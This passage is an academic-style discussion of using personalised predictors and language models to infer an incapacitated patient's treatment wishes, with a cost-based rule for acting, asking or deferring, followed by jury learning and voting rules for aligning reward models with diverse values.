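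This doesn't really count against step 2, because a correlation can be evidence of what S would choose without explaining why. Earp and colleagues also point out that we don't demand reasons from relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would want tube feeding, we would accept his report even if he didn't know why. This comparison supports the personalised predictor more than the population-based one, because the husband's evidence came from S herself.

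A personalised predictor could also show the evidence behind its prediction. Earp and colleagues give the example of an old email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father lost the ability to communicate, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could then judge whether the remark still applied. The title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* suggests a dilemma for personalised predictors ("P4s"). If the records contain a clear statement, we don't need a prediction, and if they don't, a prediction may not help. But a predictor could still help by finding the email among thousands of others. Several weak clues can also add up to a useful prediction when none would settle the question alone, as they did in the survey data.

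Step 3 faces a different problem, because a choice can match your values without being your own decision. If a friend always ordered the meal Ana was about to choose, Ana would get what she wanted but would never decide what to eat. S can't make the decision now, so this objection applies equally whether doctors rely on her husband or a computer. But she could have decided in advance who or what doctors should rely on.

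People do have preferences about this. Someone might accept a prediction based on a medical questionnaire but object to one based on their social media posts. Many people want their family to decide, but in research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Step 3 should therefore let the best evidence guide the decision unless the person would have objected to using it. Step 3 also assumes that we should follow the patient's values at all. Five of the 26 people interviewed about predictors wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

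Even then, a predictor has to predict the right thing. A patient with a severe fear of needles might refuse a drip that would let them live as they wished. Earp and colleagues agree with another of their critics that in such a case a predictor should follow the patient's deeper values rather than the refusal. But the tests so far compare predictions with the answers people gave, so they can't show whether a predictor does this. Some people's answers also change too much to reveal a settled wish.

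### When to ask, defer or act

A bad film suggestion wastes an evening, and the viewer's low rating helps improve later suggestions. If doctors wrongly stop S's feeding, she dies and nobody learns that the prediction was wrong. If they wrongly continue it, she may spend years in a condition she would have hated, but they can still stop it later.

We can use these costs to decide when a prediction is good enough. Let *p* be the chance that S would want the feeding to continue, *W* the cost of wrongly stopping it and *C* the cost of wrongly continuing it. The expected costs are

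$$\text{stop}=pW,\qquad \text{continue}=(1-p)C$$

Stopping is better than continuing if *p* is less than *C*/(*C* + *W*). The doctors could also look for more evidence, for example by reading S's messages or talking to her friends. This is worth doing if it would settle the question and do less expected harm than either stopping or continuing.

Suppose wrongly stopping costs 100, wrongly continuing costs 20, and looking for evidence costs 5.

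| Chance that S would want feeding | Stop now | Continue now | Look for evidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 19.6 | 5 | Stop |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 5 | Look for evidence |
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 5 | Continue |

With these numbers, doctors should act on the prediction alone only if the chance that S would want the feeding is below 5% or above 75%. At 20%, S would probably refuse, but if there were no way to learn more, it would still be better to continue, because wrongly stopping is five times as bad as wrongly continuing. For a film, a bad suggestion might count as a loss of 1 and the annoyance of an extra question as 0.5. A 20% chance of a bad suggestion is an expected loss of 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so the system should recommend the film without asking.

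New evidence can be worth having even though it rarely settles the question. Suppose S's husband is right 68% of the time, whether she would want feeding or refuse it, and his mistakes are unrelated to the predictor's. If he says she would refuse, the chance that she would want feeding falls from 20% to 11%, and stopping becomes the better choice. If he says she would want it, the chance rises to 35%, and the doctors should continue. Listening to him reduces the expected loss from 16 to 11.5, so it is worth up to 4.5. This is a good reason to use predictors alongside relatives' judgment rather than in place of it.

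Deferring means waiting, or leaving the decision to someone better placed. By the same rule, deferring is worthwhile if the harm from the delay is smaller than the expected reduction in harm from mistakes. Waiting makes sense if a patient may soon recover enough to answer. If a patient needs surgery within minutes, waiting could do more harm than any mistake it would prevent, and doctors may have to act on the prediction.

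The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Of the patients a predictor gives a 20% chance of wanting treatment, about one in five should actually want it. Developers can check this with people who can still answer. They shouldn't rely on how confident a language model sounds, which Earp and colleagues warn has little to do with how likely it is to be right.

How bad each mistake is also depends on the patient's values. Shalowitz and colleagues report that most Americans consider a permanent coma as bad as death or worse. If S considers wrongly continuing the feeding as bad as wrongly stopping it, doctors should stop whenever *p* is below 50%. A predictor should therefore report a probability without weighing the mistakes, because a recommendation alone would include somebody's view of which mistake is worse.

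Asking people what they want while they can still answer takes much less effort than predicting it later. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting treatment choices rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10 and then levelled off, so a short questionnaire at a routine appointment might provide most of the benefit. A predictor could also draft instructions for the person to correct and sign. The person would then have made the decision themselves, although the draft could influence their answers, just as showing people a predicted rating influences how they rate a film.

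### Juries of predicted people

Some decisions affect many people who disagree, such as whether a website should remove an offensive comment. *Jury Learning*, by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022), predicts how each annotator who labelled the training data would judge a new comment. Whoever runs the system chooses what kinds of annotators should be on a jury, and the jurors' predicted judgements determine the result. Training on the majority's labels would ignore anyone who disagreed with the majority.

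*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of personalised reward models. An AI system writes several responses to a question, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To keep up with changing values, the developers periodically ask new people a few questions and estimate their weights on the shared rewards, without relearning the rewards themselves.

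Ordinary reward models also combine people's preferences by a kind of vote, although nobody chooses the rule explicitly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, standard training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative.

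Suppose three of five people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B wins even though most people think A is best. If C is a slightly worse version of B, the result is hard to defend, because without C, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.4. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices. This method picks A with or without C, which is useful because language models often write near-duplicates.

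Freedman tested the procedure on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, giving each century different weights on six moral foundations, such as care and purity. With 20 comparisons from each juror, the fitted models ranked 86 to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the juror's true preferences. Four voting rules usually agreed on the winner when all 30 jurors came from one century, but agreed on only one of three questions when the jury was mixed. Freedman wrote the centuries' disagreements into the simulation, so the results don't show how real people would vote, but they do show that the voting rule can matter most when jurors disagree.

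Freedman also suggests keeping only jurors from the last *ω* rounds of recruitment. If the population's values move by at most *δ* per round, using older jurors adds at most (*ω* − 1)*δ*/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the public's. With five rounds and a *δ* of 0.02, the most it can add is 0.04. Keeping jurors from fewer rounds makes the jury more up to date but smaller, and so less representative.

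A patient can agree in advance to the use of a predictor, rule out particular sources and correct a draft of their instructions. If S never did so, her relatives could consent for her, or doctors could limit the predictor to public information or not use one. Earp and colleagues don't choose between these options. A juror who agreed to label some comments has not necessarily agreed to let a model vote for them on questions they have never seen. The people whose comments the website removes may not have agreed to either the labeling or the model's votes.

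Corrections also work differently in Freedman's system, where auditors can trace how each juror's model voted and operators can change the jury or the voting rule. Operators could give jurors similar control by showing them the votes cast on their behalf and letting them change those votes or withdraw. A mistake about one juror matters less than a mistake about S, because 29 others also vote. But if the models predict that unusual jurors would vote more like the majority than they really would, a diverse jury could still cast similar votes. Operators could detect this by comparing a sample of predicted votes with the jurors' own, since the jurors, unlike S, can still answer.
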